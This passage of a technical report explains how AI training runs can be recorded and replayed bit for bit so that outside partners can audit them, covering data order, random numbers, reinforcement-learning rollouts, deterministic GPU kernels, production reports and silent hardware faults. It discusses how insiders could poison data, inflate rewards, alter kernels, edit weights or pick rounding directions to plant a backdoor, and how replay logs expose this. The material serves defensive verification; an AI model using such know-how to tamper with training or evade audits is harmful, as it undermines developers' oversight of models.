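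2. **Shard order.** For each source, a second generator shuffles the shards. Its seed combines the training seed, a hash of the source's name and the number of the current pass through that source. The hash is SHA-256, a standard function, because Python's built-in hash can give different values each time the program starts.
3. **Document order.** A third generator shuffles the documents within each shard. Its seed has the same ingredients plus the shard.
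4. **Windows.** The loader joins the chosen documents into one stream, with a separator after each, and cuts off windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and learns to predict the token after each, which is why the window needs one extra.
5. **Assignment to chips.** Each step takes the next block of windows. If R processes share the data, process r takes every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R.

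For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows split across 48 GPUs, or 24 per GPU. On 24 GPUs, each GPU would process 48, but the batch would contain the same windows. A single home computer can also process the same 1,152 windows one after another. Steps used 768 windows at the beginning of the run and 2,304 at the end, so finding the windows for a given step also requires the batch schedule.

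To resume partway through a run, the loader needs a short position record. It contains the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the first generator, and the leftover tokens that do not yet fill a window. The leftover tokens take at most about 16 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, and the other items are smaller. The record does not include the number of chips, so a replay on different machines can use it unchanged.

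OPEN-1B picks sources at random and its documents vary in length, so nobody can jump straight to window one billion without a position record from nearby. Levanter's *Data Loader Design* describes Marin's loader, which avoids this problem by fixing the number of examples from each source in every batch, so it can compute any batch directly.

Loaders that pack documents into boxes also need a way to restore the boxes' contents during a replay. Zephon empties all its boxes at fixed points in the data, so a replay can start from the last such point and rebuild their contents. Böther and colleagues found that this increased the share of tokens wasted on padding by less than 0.4 percentage points. With eight processes, the position record took about 3 megabytes after 10,000 steps, hardly more than after 1,000.

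### What open developers publish

Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models whose developers release the data and recipe along with the weights. A user with enough computing power could follow these recipes to train a similar model, but not one with identical weights. Pythia's release already included the order of the data in 2023. Pythia is a family of models of different sizes for studying how training works. Its developers trained every model on the same data in the same order and published tools to rebuild the batches.

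The Olmo 3 release includes lists of files for particular mixes. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* uses one list for the pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens and another for a later mix of 100 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers sampled those 100 billion tokens from a pool of about 2 trillion, so the pool's name alone would not identify the sample. With the right files, the loader's code and the run's settings, anyone can compute the data order. But the lists identify files by path, which does not show whether their contents have changed.

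Marin publishes its mixtures, batch sizes and changes of plan in unusual detail. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* reports that the training of its 8-billion-parameter model stayed reproducible bit for bit across interruptions. Marin chose that model's data phases during training, as deadlines and new datasets came along. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the retrospective gives only an approximate step, "~174k steps", for when the team added a set of Python code. That is enough to understand the run, but an exact replay needs the exact step, so the data loader itself should record every change of mixture.

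Reconstructing the order afterwards is difficult even for people with access to the original files. Open Athena's *Snowball Hugging Face row replay* traces the documents in a pretraining dataset of 10.4 trillion tokens back to public sources. It locates 11.2 billion of the 11.7 billion documents, which contain 90% to 93% of the tokens. The rest include transformed texts, sources with no public origin, and three sources whose identifiers were not unique. Open Athena stresses that the list shows which documents were in the dataset but does not prove which tokens were used at each training step. That also depends on the tokenizer, shuffling, restarts and the saved state of the data loader, among other things.

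### Random numbers that do not depend on the machine

Training uses random numbers for more than the data order. OPEN-1B draws its initial weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations on either side. Many models also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. Some use stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random in a way that makes the rounding errors average out. For example, a value three-tenths of the way from one permitted number to the next is rounded up 30% of the time.

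A laboratory could not log all these random draws, so a replay has to generate the same numbers again. If a model with a trillion weights rounded each gradient at random once per step, logging one bit per draw would take 125 gigabytes per step.

Using the same seed is often not enough to reproduce the same random draws. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU come with different generators, which produce three different sequences from one seed. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, thousands of parallel lanes draw numbers, and the way the software divides the work determines which number each lane draws. Changing the size of the calculation can therefore give a weight a different random number.

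A counter-based generator removes this dependence. An ordinary generator keeps an internal state and changes it with each draw, so the millionth number depends on the 999,999 draws before it. A counter-based generator computes each number directly:

random value i = f(seed, i)

The function f scrambles the seed and the position i so thoroughly that the results look random. With OPEN-1B's seed of 42, the weight at position 5,000,000 always gets f(42, 5,000,000), whether one chip computes all the weights or 48 chips split the work. Each chip can compute its weights without the other chips' draws.

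For dropout or stochastic rounding, the position must also identify the step and the operation so that different calculations don't reuse the same random numbers. The record then needs only the seed, the exact function and the rule for numbering positions. A laboratory that uses ordinary generators must instead save each generator's state at every checkpoint and replay the run on the same machine layout.

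OPEN-1B avoids most of the problem by using neither dropout nor stochastic rounding. Donaghy and colleagues note that stochastic rounding would have required a counter-based random number generator inside the optimizer. A developer that uses stochastic rounding, as DeepSeek does for some gradients, may not want to give it up.

Even if a seed is repeatable, an insider could have tried many seeds and kept one that produces a data order that suits them. For this reason, some schemes derive the seed from the dataset.

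### Data that the model writes during training

After learning from existing text, most frontier models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a score called a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rollout is an answer plus any steps the model took to reach it. *BatchWeave* (2026) points out that the size and content of each batch of rollouts depend on the model at that step, so nobody can list the batches in advance.

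A replay can either generate the rollouts again or read them from storage. Generating identical rollouts is hard because the software that runs a model groups incoming requests, and the size of the group changes the order in which numbers are added. The resulting rounding differences can change a token, which then changes the text that follows. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a test with 50 trials on Qwen3-8B, in which one type of prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal operation, but deterministic mode always produced one.

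SGLang, the software in that test, needs two main changes to make generation deterministic. It must calculate in an order that does not depend on how many requests are processed together, and it must control the random choice of each token. It chooses a token by adding a random amount to each candidate's score and taking the highest. The random amounts come from a seeded hash, so the same input and seed always give the same token. These changes slowed generation by an average of 34%.

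Three projects have extended this from generation to training:

- **SGLang with slime.** LMSYS combined SGLang with slime, a reinforcement learning library, and also made the training calculations deterministic. Two separate runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. At the time, in 2025, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, and it needed further work to split a model's matrix calculations across more than two chips.
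- **vLLM with TorchTitan.** vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* addresses a related problem. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model usually compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The developers made the two match bit for bit on Qwen3 1.7B. The run was 2.4 times slower and took turns between generating and training on a single machine, which they say is uncommon in large runs.
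- **verl.** Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe settings for another library that also fix which copy of the model answers each request and in what order. Throughput typically falls by 10% to 30%, and by much more if a second model does the grading, because it must then handle one request at a time. They recommend leaving the settings off in production.

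Both LMSYS and Hu and colleagues judge success by matching curves. Matching hashes of the final weights would be stronger evidence, because small differences in the weights may not show up in a curve.

All three results also concern short exchanges on fairly small models. Frontier models learn to work as agents, calling tools such as a search engine or a program and continuing from the reply. Hu and colleagues state that verl cannot reproduce such rollouts bit for bit, because tool response times vary between runs and change the order in which the model's next requests arrive. They describe this variation as inherent to the task.

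In verl, each copy of the model has its own seed, so a request that reaches a different copy can get a different answer. If the seed depended on the conversation and turn instead, and the calculation for each request did not depend on the others processed with it, the order of arrival should not change the text. Better software could not reproduce the tool replies, however, because search results change, websites go offline, and a program that ran out of time in the original run may finish in the replay.

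So the laboratory has to store the tool replies, and it makes sense to store the rest of each rollout as well. A run that generates 100 billion tokens needs 400 gigabytes to store them at 4 bytes each, far less than the pretraining data. For each rollout, the record should contain:

- the prompt and the model's output as token numbers, because converting text back into tokens can give different ones;
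- the version of the weights that wrote it, since large runs often generate with slightly older weights;
- the probability that the generating software gave each token, if the update uses it and the training software cannot reproduce it exactly;
- every tool reply in full, including errors and timeouts, and its place in the conversation;
- the reward, with the grader's version and any human judgments;
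- the batch it entered and its position there, or the reason the system discarded it.

With these items, a replay can repeat the updates without generating any text. But such a replay does not show that the model wrote the stored outputs or that the grader gave the stored rewards. If an insider had raised some of the rewards, the replay would reproduce the effect, as it would with poisoned documents.

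If generation is deterministic, the partners can check a sample of stored rollouts by loading the weights that supposedly produced them and generating the model's turns again, using the stored tool replies as input. They can also rerun the grader if it is a program or a saved model. The log is their only record of the tool replies, so the system should hash each reply when it arrives, before anyone can edit it.

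## Controlled tests of bit-exact training: code, kernels and machine layout

A replay with the right data and random numbers still produces different weights if its software or machines round differently. The record must therefore describe the execution environment, the argument E in the formula for a training step, in enough detail to rebuild it.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software Primus, includes a checklist for making training runs reproducible. The checklist recommends using the same container (a packaged copy of the whole software installation), library versions and commit (an exact version of the source code). It also recommends keeping the machine layout constant, turning off automatic tuning and logging all settings. The table below adds items that matter in the tests in this section.

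| What to record | How it can change the weights |
|---|---|
| Source commit and any later edits | Defines the calculation |
| Container and library versions | A new version may add numbers in another order |
| Compiler version and options | Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition, which then round once instead of twice |
| Driver version | The driver may translate programs into machine code when it loads them |
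| Program chosen for each operation and size | Two programs for the same operation can add in different orders |
| Environment flags | Allow or forbid operations whose order varies |
| Chip model | Chips differ in how many products they add before rounding |
| Machine layout | Divides the sums differently |
| Communication algorithm | Sets the order in which chips combine their partial sums |

A flag that switches on deterministic training is weak evidence that the training was deterministic. Primus has one such flag, which makes the chips combine their sums in a ring, forbids several operations whose order varies, and disables automatic tuning. But the flag does not control the GPU programs specific to DeepSeek-V4. When AMD trained a small eight-layer version of that model twice and compared the training errors, two of these programs made the errors differ. The configuration that produced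 matching errors turns off all the DeepSeek-V4 programs and can fit only short texts. AMD recommends it for checking correctness, not for real training.

A laboratory should therefore run a short stretch of training twice before the main run, compare hashes of the full training state, and repeat the test after every software change.

### Why source code does not fix the arithmetic

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. Its source code often leaves open how the GPU will divide a sum. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain how the division comes about. A GPU runs thousands of small workers called threads. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, groups of threads combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Suppose a kernel has to add eight numbers:

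- With two threads, it computes (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h).
- With four threads, it may compute ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

The best number of threads depends on the chip and the size of the matrices, so engineers often leave the choice to an autotuner, which tries many configurations, times them and keeps the fastest. If two configurations are almost equally fast, a restart can reverse their ranking, and the same source code on the same chip then gives different bits.

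Source code also does not fully specify what libraries and drivers do. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source and selects a kernel based on the matrix sizes, using a rule that NVIDIA does not publish. If a program ships without machine code, the driver generates it at load time, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program.

The laboratory can close most of these gaps by saving the compiled kernels and library files, with a log of which kernel ran for each operation and size. A replay then loads the saved kernels and skips the tuning. The saved files should contain the final machine code, because another tool still has to translate PTX, the readable intermediate form that NVIDIA's compilers also produce, and may reorder a sum when it does.

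Engineers can also compare software versions without training anything, by comparing their compiled kernels. Yang and colleagues built a checker that tests whether two kernels in PTX, or AMD's counterpart, always give the same bits. Any pair it reports as equivalent is equivalent, but it can miss some equivalent pairs. Engineers could use it to check whether a mid-run update changed the arithmetic. The checker does not cover the final translation into machine code.

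Saving only the compiled program would create a security problem, because a replay would reproduce an insider's changes to a kernel just as it reproduces the effect of poisoned documents. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how free-software projects such as Debian address this with "reproducible builds". Anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file, which exposes any code that a build server has inserted. If the training record contains the source, the build instructions and the compiler, one partner in a shared laboratory could rebuild the kernels on its own machines and compare them with the files that ran.

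### How much the machine layout matters

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small mixture-of-experts models with the same seed, data and settings under nine machine layouts. Two runs with the same layout matched in every bit. With a different layout, the models' predictions differed very slightly after eight steps, and the difference then grew quickly. By the end, it was about 80% as large as the difference between two models that started from different random weights, and 92% of the routing decisions had changed.

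The router causes much of this divergence. When two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The chosen expert then learns from a token it would not otherwise have seen. In 32-bit arithmetic, runs of a model without experts ended only 12% as far apart as runs of the model with experts, but in 16-bit the figure was 58%.

All the layouts produced models of the same quality, so test results would not reveal a missing or false layout entry. Earlier changes had a larger effect, as in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. Switching layouts after 10% of the run changed the final model substantially, while switching after 84% barely changed it. Xin's models had at most 117 million weights and were trained on 20 million tokens, so the percentages may not hold for frontier models.

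Under some settings, the machine layout affects more than rounding. Many systems balance work between experts using statistics computed separately on each machine, so changing the number of machines changes the result even in exact arithmetic. The record needs to show which rules the system applied per machine and which to the whole batch.

### Fixing the order of addition

A laboratory can make rounding repeatable by fixing the order of every sum, logging what determined the order, or logging how the results were rounded. Fixing the order slows most operations only slightly if the chips and layout stay the same. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that large batches usually keep a GPU busy without splitting the sums in a matrix multiplication, so forbidding such splits has little effect on speed.

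Determinism can considerably slow the gradient calculation for attention. FlashAttention-3, a common kernel for this calculation, divides a text into blocks and assigns them to the GPU's many processors, which add their contributions to shared totals. In the fast mode, these additions happen in no fixed order. The deterministic mode fixes the order by making each processor wait its turn, which cuts the calculation's throughput by up to 37.9%.

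Much of the waiting happens because the processors all need the same total at once. DASH starts each processor on a different total. With four processors and four totals, the first works through totals 1, 2, 3, 4, the second through 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on. No two processors need the same total at the same time, and the order of addition for each total stays fixed. In language models, each token can usually draw only on earlier ones, which gives the processors unequal amounts of work. For these models, DASH either pairs long tasks with short ones or processes the blocks in reverse.

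On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, these schedules made the deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times faster. Complete model layers, which also do other work, ran about 5% faster on average. With full attention over 16,384 tokens, however, the staggered schedule was slightly slower than the original. Even if the largest speedup applied where determinism slows the calculation most, deterministic attention gradients would still run about a fifth slower than in the fast mode. The staggered schedule adds in a different order from the original, which can produce different bits, so the record must identify the schedule.

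Chips may round individual operations differently, so a fixed order of operations can still give different results on different chip models. *RepDL*, an open-source library from Microsoft, therefore combines a fixed order with correct rounding, which returns the representable number nearest to the exact answer. *Verde* (2025) introduces a similar library, RepOps, which OPEN-1B uses. RepOps rewrites common operations and functions such as exponentials and sines so that they add in the same order everywhere.

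Rhyner and colleagues found no published measurement of how much RepDL slows computation. They also point out that fixing the order of summation does not guarantee identical results in low-precision formats, because different vendors' matrix units round intermediate results differently. A laboratory that trains in such a format therefore has to log the chip model even if its software fixes the order of every sum.

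### Logging what determined the order

Most GPU operations already add numbers in a repeatable order, so a laboratory can keep its fast software and log the facts that determine that order. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this for inference (running a finished model) with two standard, unmodified inference programs on rented NVIDIA GPUs.

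Repeated runs gave identical numbers as long as the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Even A100 chips from two cloud providers produced the same numbers. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

Cankaya found one source of true randomness, a kernel that adds numbers in no fixed order. It made some models with weights compressed to integers give different results each time. Switching to another kernel solved the problem for one of these models.

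A version number alone does not show whether an update changed the arithmetic. On the A100, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the values inside a model differed by 1% to 5%.

To show that these facts are enough to predict the result, Cankaya wrote software that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. All 71 million intermediate values matched for one attention block and a text of 4,000 tokens. The values for the other main type of block matched on four GPU models. Such an emulator is far slower than the original chips, but it could help if they are no longer available.

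This method can detect false entries in the record. If an insider ran a different library from the one logged, the rounding would usually reveal it. But Cankaya did not test training, in which the gradient calculations and the sums across chips can include operations whose order varies by chance. A training run therefore needs deterministic versions of those operations. With them, logging the layout, software and kernel choices is enough for a replay on matching machines.

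### Logging the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method for a client who pays a company to train a model. If the client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the training on a different type of GPU.

The company computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values. Suppose the 32-bit values were whole numbers. The company gets 2.5000001 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor repeats the calculation, gets 2.4999999 and rounds down to 2. To prevent this, the company logs that it rounded up, and the auditor uses the log to round up to 3 as well.

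The auditor must not copy every rounding direction the company used. If the company computes 2.9999999 and rounds up, it gets 3, but an auditor who computes 3.0000001 and also rounds up gets 4. The company therefore logs a direction only for results near a halfway point and marks the others "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and on fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU, and in every pairing the company and the auditor produced exactly the same weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

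The main obstacle is the size of the log. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243, and a byte has 256 values). Even so, the log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor corrected only about 21 of roughly 92 million results in each step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would need correction.

Each of these steps processed 512 tokens, so the log took about 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need about 600 petabytes, or 10,000 times the size of its training data, and a larger model would produce more entries per token. The method also requires more precise arithmetic than the finished model needs, but laboratories are moving to less precise formats to save time. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines for future work.

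The log also lets a dishonest company choose the rounding direction in the few cases near a halfway point, and so select among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to insert a chosen backdoor, but they do not analyze the question fully.

### Making the order irrelevant

A newer approach avoids rounding within the sums. Rhyner and colleagues built CertiSum for 4-bit training, where products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold their sum exactly. When it does, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In one test, the sums were exact for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. CertiSum checks for exactness during training and uses slower, exact arithmetic to recompute any results it can't confirm are exact.

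An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps reached identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In another test, researchers changed the machine layout every 40 steps, and the result still matched a run on one GPU. On the larger inputs, exact sums made each step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary 4-bit training. These tests used at most four GPUs, so they provide little evidence about the slowdown on thousands.

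A shared laboratory that keeps matching machines can replay the run with deterministic kernels and a log of the environment, which add less overhead than exact sums. Exact sums would be worth the extra overhead if the partners expected to replay the run on other chips, for example because each partner wants to use its own.

### OPEN-1B: a full run that other chips can replay

OPEN-1B is the most complete public test of a fixed order across different kinds of chip. Donaghy and colleagues trained this model of 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, with a data order that does not depend on the machines. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in six machines of eight. The system saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients on each GPU at every step.

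Engineering problems split the run into seven parts. After each restart from a checkpoint, the system repeated some steps, and the team validated the restart by comparing the hashes from the repeated steps with the original ones. The repeated steps were, in effect, short replays on the original machines.

To get the same bits on other chips, the team had to fix details that developers normally leave to the hardware:

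- **Very small numbers.** Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip.
- **Multiply and add.** Some chips round once after the two operations and others round after each. RepOps always rounds after each.
- **Averages.** An ordinary processor divides by six directly, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one-sixth. The last bit can differ, so both now multiply by the same stored value.
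- **Communication.** NVIDIA's communication library chooses its order of addition from the number of chips and their connections. The team replaced it with routines that always add in the same order.

Most of the model's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of these additions doesn't change the result.

#### How one device repeats the work of 48

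For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches of four text windows per step. A single device replays such a step by taking the role of each GPU in turn:

1. It loads the training state and processes the first GPU's six small batches, adding up their gradients in order.
2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first machine, adds the eight totals in numerical order and takes the average.
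3. It repeats this for the other five machines.
4. It combines the six machine averages in the order the cluster used, which is ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6), and averages again.
5. It applies the optimizer and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The device adds each gradient to a running total and can move unused totals to disk, so it never has to hold 48 sets of gradients in memory. It also needs a starting state, so an auditor checking step 12,345 from the published checkpoints would load the one from step 12,300 and replay 45 steps.

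#### What it cost

On one machine with eight GPUs, the reproducible system ran 6.8 times slower than an optimised 16-bit PyTorch version of the same model. The gap narrowed to 5.2 times on six machines, mainly because the faster PyTorch version spent a larger share of its time on the slow network. A 16-bit version of RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The team chose 8-bit integers to reduce this slowdown, but the training error then drifted about 0.2 away from that of the PyTorch version (the final error was about 2.6).

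Hashing took another 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. Including it raises the slowdown on those machines from 5.2 to about 6.7 times. The system copied the training state from the GPUs to the main processor for hashing, and Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPUs would remove nearly all of this extra time. A laboratory could also hash only every tenth step, but a mismatch would then narrow the search only to a span of ten steps.

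Much of the slowdown comes from making the run replayable on any supported chip. The record therefore doesn't have to specify the chip model, but it must still specify the order in which the cluster adds numbers.

#### Is it fully auditable?

Donaghy and colleagues call OPEN-1B fully auditable. They write that the whole run results in a single hash that proves the model was trained as declared, though it proves this only if someone has recomputed the steps behind it. At the speed measured on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to recompute a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. The team therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. Together they would have to cover all 80,957 steps, because any step that nobody replays could contain tampering.

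The evidence for replay on a single device is also incomplete. Rhyner and colleagues note that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. The team has released software for such a replay, which anyone can test, but the hash comparisons after the restarts used the original cluster.

The paper also describes RepOps as proprietary, although the team released the training code. Auditors who cannot read the arithmetic library have to trust it, because a replay would repeat any alteration hidden there. The partners in a shared laboratory should insist on access to the source code of any such library, and one of them could write an independent version to compare results.

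OPEN-1B is far from frontier scale. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 1,000 times as many weights and trained on more than 80 times as many tokens. Larger runs also often route tokens to experts and split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, and OPEN-1B did neither. These techniques add sums across chips, and engineers must fix or log the order of those sums.

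## What developers report from large production runs

The OPEN-1B team built its run around replay. Developers of much larger models have no outside auditor to satisfy, but several make parts of their training repeatable because it helps them find bugs and faulty chips. Their reports show how much of a replay already works at scale. They also show how often a large run departs from its original plan, and the training record has to capture each departure.

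### Steps that developers can already repeat

Bitwise reproducible training goes back at least to PaLM, a family of Google language models with up to 540 billion weights. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues explain in *OpGuard* (2026) that restarting PaLM's training from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. They consider this rare elsewhere because Google had to constrain its entire hardware and software stack to achieve it.

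Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes replay in a more recent run, which used several groups of 8,960 TPU chips in multiple data centres. When the measurements from a training step look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums from each chip to find the source of any error. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. The system finds a faulty chip within minutes, while finding one in earlier runs could take many hours. However, it only repeats steps that look suspicious, so it can miss an error that leaves the measurements normal.

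Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with 560 billion weights on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, made every computation and communication operation deterministic, and reports that re-running any step reproduced the training error bit for bit.

Speed was the main difficulty. The standard deterministic form of one operation that adds up gradients ran up to 50 times slower than the ordinary version, until Meituan redesigned it to match the ordinary version's speed. The company's deterministic kernel for attention gradients runs at 95% of the ordinary kernel's speed, a smaller slowdown than in the controlled tests above.

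In this run, the system sometimes has to undo an optimizer update, which affects the record. Rounding has already discarded some digits, so reversing the arithmetic would not restore the original bits, and the system keeps a copy of the earlier values instead. The run also started from weights that Meituan had grown from a smaller trained model, so a replay from the very beginning would need that model's training record too.

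DeepSeek wrote deterministic kernels for the three parts of its V4 models where the order of addition could vary:

- **Attention gradients.** Each processor on the chip adds its contributions in its own buffer, and a final step combines the buffers in a fixed order.
- **Expert layers.** Several chips may send results to the same chip at once. The system works out the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sender a separate buffer, so arrival times don't matter.
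- **A small matrix multiplication.** The kernel splits long sums into parts, saves each part separately, and leaves a second kernel to add them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek's stated reasons are to find hardware and software faults and to trace the causes of sudden jumps in the training error. It describes the slowdown as minimal but gives no figure, and its account of the kernels includes no results from re-running training steps.

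*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance also keeps deterministic settings on all the time in its production runs, so that a later replay uses the same kernels and communication order. It reports that this changed step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The change in step time is surprisingly small, given that even Meituan's improved attention kernel loses 5%. Perhaps most of ByteDance's kernels were already deterministic.

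These are short descriptions by the companies themselves, and none comes with a training record that outsiders could check. The replays are also short. The ByteDance system that Zheng and colleagues describe usually repeats fewer than 100 steps, on the cluster that ran them, soon after something goes wrong. This is good evidence that a laboratory can replay a short segment while the original machines and software are still in place, but the partners in a shared laboratory might need to replay one a year later.

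Meituan's claim also covers only the training error. A case from ByteDance shows that the training error can match even when the calculation has already gone wrong.

### Finding the first difference

ByteDance was training a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs when an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. It had corrupted a few numbers in a gradient at step 3,080. The training error at that step still matched a correct run exactly, and at the next step it differed by only 0.00001.

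ByteDance and the University of Michigan built OpGuard for such cases. It compares a suspect run with a reference run in three stages:

1. It runs both for a few steps to find the operations they share, such as an attention block or a layer normalization.
2. It runs the training and computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each shared operation.
3. It lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for small differences in order, and reports the first pair that does not match.

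Engineers know to look for the cause at the first point where the two runs differ, because everything before it was the same. This comparison only works if both runs start from the same state and use the same data, random draws and reduction order.

Zhou and colleagues report that engineers used OpGuard to diagnose 20 production failures on jobs of up to 512 chips. For the 11 with reliable logs, diagnosis by hand had taken between four hours and 14 days. Engineers estimated 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard, counting only the time to read the results and confirm the cause, not to re-run the training.

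The more OpGuard checks, the more it slows training. Its always-on mode, which checks only data passing between chips, adds at most about 1% to training time. The usual debugging mode adds 25% to 45%, and checking every operation adds 80% to 95%. Saving all the numbers in full would make training about 3,000 times slower.

OpGuard's fingerprints are too weak for a record that must resist tampering by an insider. The system cuts the data into 32-bit pieces and records, for each of the 32 bit positions, whether the number of ones across the pieces is odd or even. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but flipping the same bit in two weights doesn't, because the count changes by two or zero. Swapping two rows of weights doesn't change it either. A shared laboratory could use fingerprints that take little compute to catch accidents, but it needs cryptographic hashes for its commitments.

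Two of the 20 failures also show how an ordinary event can change the weights:

- After a restart, a clash between two names set the optimizer's step counter to zero, and the run immediately diverged.
- A routine test of the averaged weights overwrote values that training then used again.

A replay that restored the counter correctly, or left out the test, would not match the original run. The record should therefore show each restart and each mid-run test, and the replay should run the same code.

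### Silent hardware errors

A chip can also produce a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that a cloud provider had removed from service. According to Zheng and colleagues, the paper showed that a fault can make the weights drift badly while the training error looks normal.

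Such faults are rare on a single chip but likely in a large run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a 60-day run on 10,000 GPUs would have seven or eight. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from Meta that imply about one incident every eight days on 16,000 GPUs. These counts include only errors that were noticed.

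Zheng and colleagues describe a confusing case of such a fault. ByteDance engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The training error jumped in the first two runs, and the next two went normally. At least four of the others failed, at different steps from the first two. A software bug would usually cause failures at the same point each time. The engineers eventually traced the problem to a defective GPU.

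Defective GPUs are hard to find in advance. Some fail only with particular kernels or ranges of numbers, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them. Error correction in the chip's memory does not catch these faults, because they occur in the arithmetic. About 40% of the defects that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service. Passing a test before the run is therefore weak evidence that a chip worked correctly throughout it.

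These errors matter for the record because a faithful replay will not reproduce them. In the notation used earlier, if a fault occurs at step *t*, S(t+1) differs from what F would have produced from the recorded inputs, and all later states build on the corrupted one. A replay on healthy chips that starts before the fault will reach different weights, even if the laboratory recorded everything and nobody cheated.

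An undetected fault, however, spoils the check of only one segment, because a replay from the first checkpoint after the fault starts from the corrupted state and should match again. If the laboratory notices the fault and returns to an earlier checkpoint, the error does not affect the final model, and the record only needs to show the rollback.

### Telling a fault from tampering

A secret edit to the weights causes the same kind of mismatch as a fault, so the partners need more than the hashes of two checkpoints to tell them apart. They could first repeat the replay on a second set of machines. If the two replays match each other but not the original, the original run probably departed from its record, and the partners can find where by comparing hashes taken within each step. OPEN-1B already logged most of these hashes on every GPU.

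| Where the first mismatch appears | Likely causes | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two replays | Faulty chip in a replay, or a race condition | Kernel log and the identity of each chip |
| In the batch | Altered data, or a data change that nobody logged | Hash of each batch and the rule for the data order |
| In one chip's gradient | Hardware fault, race condition, or altered software on that chip | Gradient hash from each chip, with its serial number |
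| In the total, although each chip's gradient matches | Different reduction order, or a fault in communication | Communication settings, layout and a hash of the total |
| In the new weights, although the total gradient matches | Edited weights, or a fault during the update | Hashes of weights and optimizer state before and after each update |
| At a restart | Unlogged rollback, incomplete checkpoint or edited checkpoint | Restart entry with the hash of the loaded checkpoint |

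The table narrows the search but does not always identify the cause. An insider who controls the software on one chip could send a false gradient that looks like a hardware fault. The serial number lets the partners rerun the calculation on the same chip. A defective chip may repeat the error. If the chip is healthy, the cause is more likely the software or the person running it.

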